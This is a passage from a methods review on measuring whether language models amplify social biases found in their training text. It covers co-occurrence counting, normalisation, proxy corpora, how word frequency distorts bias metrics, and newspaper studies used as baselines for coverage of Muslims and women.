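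Simple counts also include sentences that quote or reject a stereotype. "It is a myth that all nurses are women" puts "nurses" near "women", and "Muslim leaders condemned the attack" puts "Muslim" near "attack", but neither sentence endorses the link. Counts that include such sentences are therefore a poor measure of what writers believe. They may be a better measure of what a model could learn, because the words do occur together, but a model can also learn from the rest of the sentence, which a simple count ignores.

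### Choosing the window and the rule

The window is the stretch of text in which two words count as occurring together. A narrow window misses the pronoun in the next sentence, and a wide one picks up pronouns that belong to other people. Window sizes differ greatly between studies. *How far can bias go?* uses single sentences, and Bommasani and Liang use three by default. Apsel and Jones, in *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models*, use five words on each side to match the settings of GloVe, an older program that represents words as lists of numbers.

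Any window also misses indirect links. Two words can become associated because they appear near the same other words, even if they rarely appear near each other. Apsel and Jones repeated ten well-known tests of association, two on neutral topics such as flowers and insects and eight on social ones. They found nine of the ten associations in direct co-occurrence and five in shared neighbours. The tenth, the stereotype that mental illness is more temporary than physical illness, appeared only in shared neighbours. A count of word pairs would have missed that bias, and if a model had learned it from the corpus, it might have seemed to originate in the model.

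Once the window is fixed, the researcher needs a rule for deciding whether it links the concept to a group. The two studies of occupations use different rules:

- Bommasani and Liang count a passage for a group if it contains one of the group's words and no word for any other group. Each passage counts once.
- *How far can bias go?* adds up all the gendered words in the sentences that mention the occupation. "She finished her shift before she ate" counts three times for women.

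The first rule discards passages that mention both men and women. In Bommasani and Liang's pilot experiments on Wikipedia, this made the matches more accurate and caused few to be missed. But the discarded passages are not a random sample. If female nurses often appear alongside male doctors, the count will omit many of them. The second rule keeps these passages but gives more weight to writing with many pronouns, such as fiction.

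### From counts to shares

Raw counts mostly reflect how common the words are. The usual solution is normalisation, the step in DivDist that turns counts into shares. Any text that reveals no gender is left out of the total. Apsel and Jones instead compare the number of co-occurrences with the number expected by chance:

PPMI = max(log₂[P(w₁, w₂) / (P(w₁)P(w₂))], 0)

Here P(w₁, w₂) is the probability that the two words occur in the same window, and P(w₁) and P(w₂) are the probabilities of each word on its own. A pair that occurs twice as often as chance would predict scores 1. Comparing against chance corrects for a corpus that mentions men more often overall. Negative scores often rest on very few cases, which makes them noisy, as with any measure of rare words, so this measure replaces them all with zero. A pair that occurs half as often as expected therefore gets the same score as an unrelated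 pair, and the measure can't show that a corpus separates women from engineering.

### Automatic counts against human readers

Bommasani and Liang tested their automatic counts against human judgement for eight professions in English Wikipedia. People read passages and decided which gender, if any, each passage associated with the profession. With one-sentence passages, the rank correlation between human and automatic results was 0.73. The correlation rose to 0.81 with two sentences and 0.90 with three, and stayed at 0.90 with four and five.

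To check that the human judgements were consistent, five language-processing researchers who were not involved in the project labelled the same 40 passages. Their agreement was 0.79 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, so people can do the task reliably.

Eight professions are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval is roughly 0.5 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.90, and roughly 0.05 to 0.95 for 0.73. The apparent advantage of three sentences over one could easily be due to chance. The professions were also easy cases. Two are "businessman" and "businesswoman", which state the gender, and Bommasani and Liang picked the other six because their workforces are very unequal by gender. The test shows that automatic counts can distinguish carpenters from nurses, but a study of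 220 occupations also requires ranking many that are close together. Wikipedia is also more carefully edited than much of the web.

A more important limitation for measuring amplification is that a rank correlation shows only whether two methods put the professions in the same order, while the formulas need the shares themselves. Bommasani and Liang publish scores from −0.5 to 0.5. If these are women's share minus one half, as the scores for the two gendered titles suggest, the shares are as follows.

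| Profession | Women's share, human judgement | Women's share, automatic count |
|---|---|---|
| Businessman | 0.0% | 15.9% |
| Carpenter | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Soldier | 2.7% | 14.2% |
| Pilot | 8.3% | 23.5% |
| Librarian | 39.5% | 22.5% |
| Dancer | 66.7% | 53.9% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 59.7% |
| Businesswoman | 100.0% | 95.3% |

The order is nearly the same in both columns, but the professions differ much less in the automatic count. Carpenters and nurses are 87 points apart in the human readers' count and 47 points apart in the automatic one. The difference shrinks because the automatic count is wrong for passages where the only female words refer to someone else, such as a wife or a daughter. Such passages must account for the 15.9% for businessmen, since none of them should be women.

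A simple model reproduces this pattern. It assumes that in 40% of the passages counted, the gendered word refers to someone other than the worker, and that a quarter of those other people are women. An occupation that is 90% female in the corpus is then measured as 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 25% = 64% female, and one that is 10% female is measured as 16% female. The measured gap between the two occupations is 48 points instead of 80.

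This can make a model appear to amplify a bias when it does not. A model asked to write a few lines about a nurse will often mention nobody else, so nearly all the pronouns will refer to the nurse. If the model has learned the true share of 90%, its output will show about 90%. Compared with the corpus count of 64%, that will look like 26 points of amplification. Using the same program on both texts does not solve this, because the program makes more mistakes on the corpus. The researcher would have to have people read a sample of each text, use it to estimate the program's error on that text, and correct for it.

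### The text on disk and the text learned

Even an accurate count of a public corpus may not match the text that the model was trained on, because developers filter documents, remove duplicates and release new versions, often under the same name. Of the nine corpora for which Elazar and colleagues list a model, six are not the exact version used to train it. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American language in 12 public corpora, leaves out copyright-restricted parts of the Pile and RedPajama, so its counts may not match the text used to train models when those parts were available.

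Developers also give some sources more weight than others, either by copying documents in the corpus or by passing over a source several times during training. The Pile does the former. In it, Elazar and colleagues found 139 million documents that had at least one exact copy, more than 60% of the total. Removing these copies before counting would make the count less faithful to what the models read. If the repetition happens only during training, the researcher has to add it:

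share = Σ wₛ c(o, g, s) / Σ wₛ c(o, s)

Here wₛ is the number of times training passes over source s, c(o, g, s) is the number of passages in that source that link occupation o to group g, and c(o, s) is the number that link the occupation to any group. Suppose web pages and books each contain 1,000 passages that link nurses to a gender, and that the link is to women in 80% of the web passages and 50% of the book passages. Counting each source once gives women a share of 65%. If training passes over the web pages once and the books three times, the weighted share is 57.5%.

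A more direct method is to count in the batches of text that the model received during training. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) did this for OLMo by searching about 2 trillion tokens for 10,000 terms. Its counts for the finished model were very close to those from What's In My Big Data. The slope of the best-fitting line was 0.94 rather than 1 because counting by whole document slightly overestimates co-occurrence. Training cuts text into sequences, so two words from the same long document may never reach the model together. Counting in batches can also show which text a model had received by any point in training, which an ordinary index can't.

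If the model is an assistant, the count has to include data from the later stages of training too. infini-gram's documentation lists an index of 4.58 trillion tokens for the OLMo 2 pretraining mixture, and indexes of about 4.61 trillion tokens named after assistants built from it. The later stages add so little data that they would hardly change a share calculated over the whole corpus. But post-training can have a large effect on behaviour despite its small size, so counting its data separately is more informative than adding it to the rest.

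### When the corpus is secret

Most commercial developers do not publish their training data, so researchers who study their models have to use a substitute. OpenWebText and RedPajama are public imitations of the training data for GPT-2 and LLaMA, respectively. For newer closed models, researchers often use Common Crawl, C4 or the Pile.

The gap between a model and a proxy corpus, like the gap between a model and the world, has two parts. The first is the difference between the model and its training corpus, and only this part can be amplification. The second is the difference between the training corpus and the proxy, which nobody outside the company can measure. If 80% of the engineers in a model's output are men, compared with 72% in the proxy, the eight-point gap may only mean that the undisclosed training corpus contained more technical forums. A Common Crawl release from 2025 can also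 contain pages written after the model's training ended, some of them by other models.

Using several proxy corpora is a useful precaution. If men make up 68% to 75% of engineers in every proxy, a difference between the proxies and the actual training data could more easily explain a figure of 78% in the model's output than one of 95%. But public corpora share many web pages, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. They also lack a company's licensed books and private fine-tuning data.

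A proxy corpus can be adequate for a narrower question. Apsel and Jones wanted to know whether simple co-occurrence could account for the biases that earlier work had found in GloVe, which was trained on Common Crawl. They found the same biases in a sample of C4 with only 67.2 million tokens. This makes co-occurrence a plausible source, and the exact strength of the biases matters little for that purpose. To show that GloVe had amplified the biases, they would have needed to measure their strength in its own training text.

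### How much of a web corpus is news

Some studies compare a model with the press instead of its training corpus, for instance with how newspapers write about Muslims. The accuracy of this substitute depends on the share of the corpus's passages about Muslims that come from the press, which may be much larger than the press's share of the whole corpus. Suppose 40% of news passages about Muslims mention violence, compared with 5% of other passages about Muslims. If news supplies a tenth of all passages about Muslims, the figure for the corpus is 8.5%. A model that mentions violence in 20% of its passages about Muslims would then be well below the press figure but more than double the corpus figure.

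Measured shares are hard to find even for whole corpora. The closest figure comes from Elazar and colleagues, who counted the pages from each website in C4. The most common source, nytimes.com, supplied less than 0.05% of the 365 million pages. C4 therefore draws on many different sites, but news could still make up a large share of it, because thousands of smaller outlets may add up. When measured by tokens instead of pages, the largest source was Google's patent site.

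Lazzaroni and colleagues estimate that their news collection, Infini-News, contains 1.19 trillion tokens, about as many as RedPajama. This total shows how much news is available but not what share of a model's training data is news, because developers filter their web data and Infini-News keeps every duplicate. However, a researcher could roughly estimate how much of C4 is news by looking up the collection's 103,052 web domains in C4's list of addresses.

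Infini-News has gaps as a press baseline. It lacks articles behind paywalls, and the number of articles per month fell from mid-2023, when many publishers began to block crawlers. About 22% of the articles come from outlets in the United States and 37% are in English, so a researcher interested in American newspapers would have to select their articles. The Infini-News interface can filter the articles it retrieves by publisher, country, language and topic, but these filters don't apply to its total counts.

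### Online content and the census

The gap between text and the world described earlier for occupations also exists for age. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. Women looked younger than men on every platform. For celebrities, whose real ages are public, the average difference was 6.5 years on the film site IMDb and 3.3 years in images from Wikipedia. Yet US census data show no clear age difference between working men and women from 2009 onwards.

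Guilbeault and colleagues also matched 867 categories in Google Images to occupations in the census. Because the census does not give age and gender together for single occupations, they compared whole industries. The age gaps between women and men in the images were only weakly correlated with those in the census (0.13). In the production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but the images showed men as older.

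This is good evidence that online images differ from the workforce, but it does not supply a reference distribution for a language model. For text, Guilbeault and colleagues examined nine language models instead of counting words in a corpus. In GPT-2 Large, the more strongly a social category was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with old age, with a correlation of 0.87. They present this as evidence about online text, but it could also reflect something the model added. The same is true of their ChatGPT experiment. Nature Asia reports that the model wrote 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations and made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average. This differs from the census, but it is unknown how much of the difference was already in the training text. For GPT-2, a researcher could estimate this by counting how often words for age occur near words for men and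 women in OpenWebText.

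## Rare words, rare groups and the effect of frequency

An accurate count can still be too small to support a comparison. Frequency also directly affects some measures of association, and it affects how well a model learns an association. Small counts and unsuitable measures can make a model appear to weaken or strengthen an association that it has reproduced correctly, but when a model learns rare words poorly, the association it learns actually differs from the one in the training text.

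### Small counts and selected extremes

Suppose a corpus reveals the gender of four beekeepers, three of them women, and of 4,000 nurses, 3,000 of them women. The share is 75% in both cases, but the 95% interval runs from 30% to 95% for beekeepers and from 73.6% to 76.3% for nurses. These are Wilson intervals, which suit small samples:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share, n is the number of mentions and z is 1.96. The simpler margin of error in the previous section would put the upper limit for beekeepers at 117%, which is impossible.

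If the search covered the whole corpus, the count of three women and one man among beekeepers has no sampling error in the usual sense. The interval around the 75% share of women then shows how uncertain the underlying tendency is with only four mentions. If a model makes 60% of its beekeepers women, that may be a reasonable estimate given the four mentions and everything else the model learned about similar work.

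Small counts distort results more when researchers select the most skewed pairs of group and concept, which look like the clearest stereotypes. Suppose a corpus mentions each of 1,600 rare occupations four times, and each mention is equally likely to be of a woman or a man. By chance, about 400 of the occupations will have three women and about 100 will have four. Researchers who select these 500 as female-dominated will find that women make up 80% of the mentions on average. A model that has learned the real tendency will make half of these workers women, and this 30-point drop, an example of regression to the mean, will look like "de-amplification".

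The mean increase formula makes this selection automatically, because it includes only the group with more than its equal share. In the example, 600 occupations are tied, and in the other 1,000 the leading group has an average share of 80%. The formula gives (1,000/1,600) × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.19. The directional formula takes the direction of each association from the same counts, so it has the same problem.

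Real occupations do differ, so only part of a skew is due to chance. If the true shares vary around 50%, the best estimate of the tendency behind an observed share x is approximately

0.5 + r(x − 0.5), where r = V / (V + E/n)

V is the variance of the true shares, and E is the average of p(1 − p) across occupations. If the true shares have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, V is 0.04 and E is 0.21. For an occupation with four mentions, r is 0.43, so an observed 75% suggests a true share of about 61%. With 4,000 mentions, r is almost 1, and the estimate stays at 75%.

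Selecting pairs by the model's output has the opposite effect. The pairs with the most extreme output will include some that were extreme by luck, so comparing them with the corpus will make the model appear to amplify bias. One remedy is to choose the pairs using a random half of the texts and measure them in the other half, though this makes the margin of error about 1.4 times as wide.

### Pointwise mutual information

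The PPMI measure that Apsel and Jones used is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, with negative values set to zero. Without that change, the formula is:

PMI(x, Y) = log [P(x, Y) / (P(x)P(Y))]

Here x is a single word, and Y can be a whole list, such as all the female words.

PMI tends to be high and erratic for rare words. In a corpus of a million windows, 10,000 of which contain "she", a word that occurs only once, near "she", has a PMI of log₂ 100, or 6.6. A word that occurs 1,000 times, 500 of them near "she", has a lower PMI of log₂ 50, or 5.6, despite the much stronger evidence that it is associated with "she". If the rare word's only occurrence had been away from "she", its PMI would have been minus infinity.

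To measure gender bias, a researcher can subtract a word's PMI with male words from its PMI with female words. As Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, explain, the frequency of the word itself then cancels out:

PMI(x, A) − PMI(x, B) = log [P(x | A) / P(x | B)]

A is the list of female words and B is the list of male words. The result has the same form as Bordia and Bowman's score for single words. The subtraction removes the general advantage of rare words but leaves the noise. In English Wikipedia, the scores varied more widely for rarer words, although no frequency range was strongly biased on average.

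### Embedding scores change with frequency

Many studies measure bias with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that programs such as GloVe use to represent words. Words used in similar contexts should get similar numbers. The usual gender score is a word's average similarity to female words minus its average similarity to male words.

Valentini and colleagues tested whether such scores depend on frequency by shuffling the text of Wikipedia, which has about 1.7 billion tokens. They made five versions that kept each word's frequency but randomized word order. No word in a shuffled text has a real association with either gender, so the scores should have been close to zero. But common words still scored as male with both GloVe and word2vec, another embedding program, and the effect was large for words that occurred around 10,000 times or more. Rare words scored as female on average with GloVe.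 The likely source is the imbalance between the gendered words, since "he" occurs 11.8 million times in the corpus and "she" 3.5 million times. The PMI-based score showed only a slight male skew, about the same at every frequency.

A second experiment, in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022), deleted whole sentences containing "he" at random and left the rest intact. This reduced the occurrences of "he" from about 11.7 million to a million, then to 100,000 and finally to 10,000, while the frequency of "she" hardly changed. Random deletion does not alter the kinds of sentence in which "he" appears, so the ranking of words by gender should have stayed much the same.

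With GloVe, common words moved towards whichever pronoun was more common, and rare words moved towards the rarer one. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" as more male than "wrestler". With FastText, a third program, every group of words scored as female on average. Changing the frequency of "european" relative to "african", or of "poor" relative to "rich", had the same effect.

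This matters for amplification because a model may write about women more or less often than its corpus does. Post-training raised women's share in OLMo 3, for instance. Such a shift alone could change the apparent link between gender and occupation if a researcher compared scores from embeddings trained on the corpus and on the model's output. An odds ratio between two occupations avoids this problem, because deleting nine-tenths of the male mentions at random would divide the male count by about ten in both occupations and leave the odds ratio unchanged, apart from chance.

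Frequency can also create false links between a text and the world. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) trained embeddings on tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas, drawn from a collection of 1.12 billion. They measured how much closer Black names were to unpleasant words than white names were, and compared this bias with five measures of racial attitudes and segregation. They added controls to a regression rather than shuffling or resampling the text, and the controls changed the strength of the link between the embedding bias and each measure.

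| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Standard | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Black share of population | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

The standard controls include poverty, education and population density, and each of the last two rows controls only for the variable it names. None of the five links was statistically significant when the control was the frequency of Black names. The proposed explanation is that embeddings place words of similar frequency close together and positive words are generally more common than negative ones, so rare names end up near negative words. Black names are rare in tweets from areas where few Black people live.

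van Loon and colleagues call the measured bias a complete artefact. The figures for implicit bias fit that conclusion well, but those for segregation do not, because the coefficient is −0.12 with any of the three sets of controls. A regression also can't rule out that areas where people seldom write Black names differ in other ways.

### What models learn about rare names

The clearest early evidence that frequency affects language models themselves came from first names. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, studied 3,757 American names in BERT, GPT-2 and two other models of that period. They counted how often each name appeared in copies or approximations of the training corpora. In C4, the median count was 163,014 for white men's names and 16,843 for Black women's. BERT represented 62% of white men's names as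 a single token, but only 8% of Black women's, and split the rest into several tokens.

They then put every name into the same 1,000 sentences and compared the model's internal representations of each name across those sentences. The rarer the name, the less its representation changed from one sentence to the next. The rank correlation between a name's frequency and the similarity of its representations ranged from −0.52 to −0.76, depending on the model and layer. A model that adjusts a name less to its context has less information to use when it links the name to a job or trait.

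The evidence on bias is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In BERT, rarer minority names were closer to unpleasant words, with a correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness, but the correlation was −0.02 with a shorter list of pleasant and unpleasant words. In the other three models, five of the six correlations for race were between −0.14 and 0.02, and the sixth was 0.23. For gender, BERT linked common women's names more strongly than rare ones with family rather than careers, so more text about a group can strengthen a stereotype as well as weaken it.

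Wolfe and Caliskan also argued that the models had overfitted rare names, tying them too closely to the few contexts where they appeared in the corpus. Part of this argument relied on how much a name's representation changed between layers. *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (Wolfe, 2022) reports an error in the code for that measurement. After the correction, the measurement no longer correlated significantly with frequency. The correction does not concern the counts, the tokens or the comparison across sentences, but it leaves much less support for the overfitting explanation.

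Jeoung et al. (2023) later concluded, in *Examining the Causal Impact of First Names on Language Models*, that name frequency has a direct effect on what models predict. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six models to fill blanks by choosing between two first names. Across 300,000 responses, the models preferred popular names, and popularity affected their choices more than race did, but less than gender or age. A test that compares common white names with rare Black ones may therefore measure popularity and race together.

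This difference in tokenization persists. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked nearly half a million names from Florida's voter register against 12 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Among 7,469 of the more common names, 47.2% of those associated with white people were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of those associated with Black people. After adjustment for frequency and length, the odds of this were still 0.42 times as high for Black names as for white names.

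### Falling back on common patterns

When a model was trained on little text about a group, it may use patterns from better-known groups. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, had OLMo-7B complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures would eat or wear. They then searched Dolma, its training corpus, for documents linking each food or garment to the culture. They counted an item as memorised if its link to that culture was unusually strong compared with its links to the others. By this test, the model had memorised 46% of the foods and 26% of the clothes.

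The model had memorised more items for cultures that were common in the corpus, and none for some rare cultures. The other items it wrote were often common everywhere, such as a T-shirt, or borrowed from another culture, such as a kimono for a Korean neighbour.

A model that relies on similar occupations to make predictions about a rare one could amplify or weaken the bias. If the rare occupation is 60% male in the corpus, the model will amplify the bias when the similar occupations are 90% male and weaken it when they are evenly split. A study that averages over many rare occupations could find almost no change because these effects cancel out, even if the model had learned little about any of them.

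Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, measured how closely a model's popularity judgements follow frequency in a corpus of 7.4 trillion tokens. They asked two OLMo 3 assistants which of two people, places, organisations, artworks or products was more popular. For the larger assistant, the rank correlation between its judgements and the corpus counts was 0.80 over all 2,000 items, but only 0.31 among rare items and 0.51 among common ones.

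The selection of items explains some of the 0.31, so the figure is not purely a measure of how well rare items were learned. For each type, Mozafari and colleagues kept the 200 rarest and the 200 most common of 5,000 items. Leaving out the middle raises the overall correlation, because almost any sensible judgement separates the two extremes. Within the rare group, the counts differ much less, so chance has more influence on the order.

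### Co-occurrence and flexible learning

What a model learns about a group depends on more than frequency. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) tested 199 pairs of a category and a feature, including 50 stereotypes about nationality or gender taken from earlier research. For "airplanes" and "fast", they measured the probability of "fast" after "airplanes are", then added details that should raise it (strong engines), lower it (broken engines) or leave it unchanged. A model passed a comparison if its probabilities were in the right order.

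They then correlated the pass rates with the PMI of each pair in the training corpus. Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters showed no relation, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.01. In models with a billion parameters or more, the correlations were positive but small, and only the largest model's, 0.13, was statistically significant. A correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation between pairs. For OLMo 3, the correlations were −0.08 with 7 billion parameters and 0.09 with 32 billion, neither significant.

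The wording of the text seemed to matter too. The pairs that both model families handled worst included "Japanese" and "hardworking". Some other low-scoring pairs had a high PMI, but much of their text was plain repetition. To test this directly, Mun and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories containing two invented categories, including "valins", who are poor. When the stories only repeated the rule, extra details that should have strengthened it did so in only 3% of comparisons. With a mixture of rules, examples, exceptions and contexts, the overall pass rate was 51%, about four points higher than with repetition alone.

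These results are relevant to how models learn associations, but they do not measure amplification. The pass rate shows whether a model adjusts an association to the context, not how strong the association is. A model could fail the test because it links Japanese people with hard work far more strongly than its corpus does. The weak correlations with PMI suggest that two groups with equal PMI in a corpus can have different associations in the model, but they do not show that co-occurrence has little effect on the strength of stereotypes.

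### Controlling for frequency

Matching the frequencies of the two groups' words is the most direct control. Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing word lists with similar average frequencies, or duplicating random documents until the frequencies balance, before training the embeddings. Both get harder as the lists get longer. Matching can also make the words less typical of their groups. Given the median counts in C4, a matched list would tend to pair unusually common Black women's names with unusually rare white men's names, and the people with those names may differ in age or social class. Matching also removes any difference in how often the groups appear, so a study has to report under-representation separately.

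A model can process names differently even when they are matched. Nayeem and Rafiei paired single-token names with names of two or three tokens, within the same race and gender group and with similar frequency and length. At an intermediate layer, the models gave more probability after single-token names to words such as "excellent" in a fellowship application and "worried" in a medical assessment. The medical difference reversed in the final layer, so the internal gap does not predict what the models would write. The single-token names may also have been more common in the training text than their partners, because tokenizers generally reserve single tokens for common strings and Nayeem and Rafiei could not observe how often each name occurred there.

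Minimum counts remove the noisiest cases. A study needs about 96 mentions that reveal a gender to estimate a share of 50% with a margin of error of 10 percentage points, and about 384 for a margin of 5 points. If only 5.5% of mentions reveal a gender, as in the English texts described earlier, the study needs about 7,000 mentions to get 384 usable ones. A cut-off of 100 occurrences is common for embeddings, but more than half of the 222,144 words that passed it in the shuffling study occurred fewer than about 320 times.

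Minimum thresholds often exclude the interesting cases. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, required each name to have a frequency of at least 200 and to belong to one racial or ethnic group at least 90% of the time. This left them with fewer names that both men and women use. In one test of stories in different languages, Le Jeune and colleagues dropped any group with fewer than 30 harmful associations, and so lost "Europe" as a target in every European language. Li and colleagues kept rare items but applied a different rule to them. If the model produced an item for five or fewer cultures, they assigned it to the culture with the strongest link, provided that the link passed a low threshold. As a result, the figures for rare and common items no longer measure quite the same thing.

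Smoothing adds a small constant to each count, which prevents infinite scores. The choice of constant matters most for rare words. If a word occurs three times near female words and never near male ones, adding 0.01 to both counts gives a ratio of 301, while adding 1 gives a ratio of 4. Adding one imaginary woman and one imaginary man to each occupation in the corpus lowers the share of women among beekeepers from 75% to 67% but leaves the share among nurses at 75%. Smoothing can therefore make a model appear to amplify a bias when it doesn't. If women are 75% of the beekeepers in 1,000 model outputs, smoothing both the corpus and the outputs leaves the model's share at 75%, eight points above the corpus share.

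Intervals avoid these distortions if they include the uncertainty on both sides. For two independent samples, the 95% margin for the difference between the model's share and the corpus's is approximately

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and n₁ are the corpus share and count, and p₂ and n₂ are the model's. Suppose women are 30 of 40 workers in the corpus and 850 of 1,000 in the output. The difference is 10 points, with a margin of 13.6, so it could easily be due to chance. Generating a million outputs instead of 1,000 would only reduce the margin to 13.4, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the corpus. With 3,000 of 4,000 workers in the corpus, the margin would be 2.6 points even with the original 1,000 outputs.

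Intervals that reflect the full uncertainty will be too wide to support a clear conclusion for many rare occupations. An inconclusive result is not evidence that the model copied an occupation's share correctly. Testing many occupations also produces false alarms. If 220 occupations are tested at the 5% level, about 11 would show a significant difference by chance even if the model had learned every share exactly.

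## Newspaper studies as baselines: Muslims, women and the news

OpenAI never released the text on which it trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, so outsiders cannot count the associations in that text. Studies of newspapers offer a substitute, since media researchers have spent decades measuring how the press writes about particular groups. Some of their figures seem directly comparable with a model's output, but the researchers chose their units and word lists to answer other questions, which limits what a comparison can show.

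### American newspapers on Muslims

Bleich and van der Veen (2018), in *Media portrayals of Muslims*, collected 853,839 articles that 17 American newspapers published between 1996 and 2015. They included any article that mentioned Islam, Judaism, Catholicism or Hinduism, or the followers of one of them, even once. The counts for the four religions add up to the total, which suggests that an article naming two religions appears under both.

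Bleich and van der Veen measured tone with sentiment lexica, which are lists of words with positive or negative values. A program adds up the values of the words in an article, adjusts for words such as "very" and "not", and divides by the article's length. Lexica differ a good deal, so the researchers averaged the scores from eight. Each lexicon contains several thousand words, but only 331 words appear in all eight with the same sign.

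A negative score alone would not show much, because newspapers prefer bad news on most subjects. To find out what is normal, Bleich and van der Veen searched the same newspapers for 17 common neutral words and collected 48,135 articles on a broad mixture of topics. They then rescaled every score:

tone = (raw score − mean of the representative articles) / standard deviation of the representative articles

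An article with a tone of 0 is as positive as the average newspaper article, and one with a tone of −1 is one standard deviation more negative.

| | Catholics | Jews | Hindus | Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 352,627 | 245,501 | 19,645 | 236,066 |
| Mean tone of the articles | 0.18 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.83 |
| Mean tone of the sentences that name the group | 0.35 | 0.06 | −0.02 | −1.10 |
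| Articles with an extremism word | under 6% | 17% | 24% | over 48% |
| Articles that name only foreign places | 2% | 5% | 15% | 11% |
| Mean tone under the most favourable conditions | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.78 | −0.26 |

The average article mentioning Muslims was more negative than 81% of the representative articles. Articles mentioning the other three groups were close to the newspaper average in tone or slightly above it. Sentences that named Muslims were more negative than the articles as a whole, so the result does not come only from passing mentions in negative stories.

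A negative score does not necessarily mean that a sentence is hostile to Muslims, however, because a lexicon is used to find unhappy words, not to identify who did what to whom. In one sample sentence with a score of about −1, the Muslims are the people who lost their homes. It reports that Bosnian Muslims rallied to demand a return to a town held by Serbs.

The figures for extremism have a similar limitation. Bleich and van der Veen marked an article as referring to extremism if the stem of "terrorist", "extremist", "fundamentalist", "radical" or "fanatic" appeared anywhere in it. An article can meet this test by quoting a Muslim politician who condemns terrorists, or by calling a tax plan radical. Adding more stems raised the percentages but did not change the main findings.

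They then tested whether subject matter explains the negative tone. Without controls, articles mentioning Muslims scored 0.95 lower than articles about the other three groups combined. Controlling for extremism words, foreign settings, tabloids, conservative newspapers and publication after the attacks of 11 September 2001 reduced the gap to 0.65, more than two-thirds of its original size. An extremism word lowered the tone by 0.64, so an article that mentioned Muslims without any such word was about as negative as an article about another group that contained one.

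The last row of the table covers the conditions most favourable to Muslims: articles published after the 2001 attacks in conservative, non-tabloid papers, with no extremism word and not set only abroad. Muslims still scored below the newspaper average. The gap between Muslims and Hindus was wider in these articles (1.04) than in the full collection (0.78).

Bleich and van der Veen conclude that negative events cannot account for the gap. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself, because the controls are crude. An article counted as foreign only if it named no American place, so a report on the war in Iraq that mentioned Washington counted as domestic. If the report also contained none of the five stems, the regression treated it like any other domestic story. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from war reporting.

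In a later book, *Covering Muslims*, Bleich and van der Veen (2021) found the same pattern in Australia, Canada and Britain. They also found that the 2001 attacks greatly increased references to terrorism and extremism but did not make the coverage more negative in the long run. The choice of years therefore matters more for a baseline that counts extremism words than for one that measures tone.

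### British coverage

Two British figures show how much a press baseline depends on definitions. Bleich and van der Veen cite a study of British newspapers from 2000 to 2008 in which 47% of the articles on Muslims were about terrorism or extremism. Their own figure is almost the same, at 48%, but it counts any article on Muslims that contains at least one of five word stems, which is a much looser test.

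The Centre for Media Monitoring's *State of British Media 2025* (2026) covers 40,913 online articles from 30 outlets. In 70% of them, the text associated Muslims or Islam with negative aspects or behaviours. The share ranged from 49% at the BBC to 93% at *The Spectator*, so the choice of outlet alone could move the baseline by 44 percentage points. The centre notes that a negative story is not necessarily biased.

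Press Gazette reports that publishers have questioned the method, which uses AI to analyse the articles, and that the Muslim Council of Britain set up the centre. Neither fact shows that the figures are wrong, but the use of AI is a particular problem when the figures serve as a baseline for judging a language model. If the program that coded the articles tends to rate text about Muslims as more negative than it is, the baseline will be too high, and a model with the same tendency will seem to match the press.

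### Women in the news

The Global Media Monitoring Project has counted women and men in the news every five years since 1995. *Who Makes the News* (Macharia, Dueñas Guzmán and Molina, 2025) reports the latest round, in which volunteers in 94 countries coded the news of a single day, 6 May 2025, by hand. They recorded 58,563 people in 30,049 stories from newspapers, radio, television and news websites. Women were 26% of the people seen, heard or spoken about in print and broadcast news, and 29% on news websites.

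The data cover only one day, but the overall figure seems stable. It was 24% in 2010 and 2015 and 25% in 2020, on days with different events. Figures for single topics are more sensitive to the day's events. Religion falls under social and legal news, where women's share dropped from 32% in 2020 to 27%. The cardinals were due to begin electing a pope the day after the monitored day, and an election in which all the candidates and voters were men may explain part of that drop. The baseline also varies by region. Women were 40% of the people in North American print and broadcast news, so a model whose invented news stories had 33% women would be above the global baseline and below the North American one.

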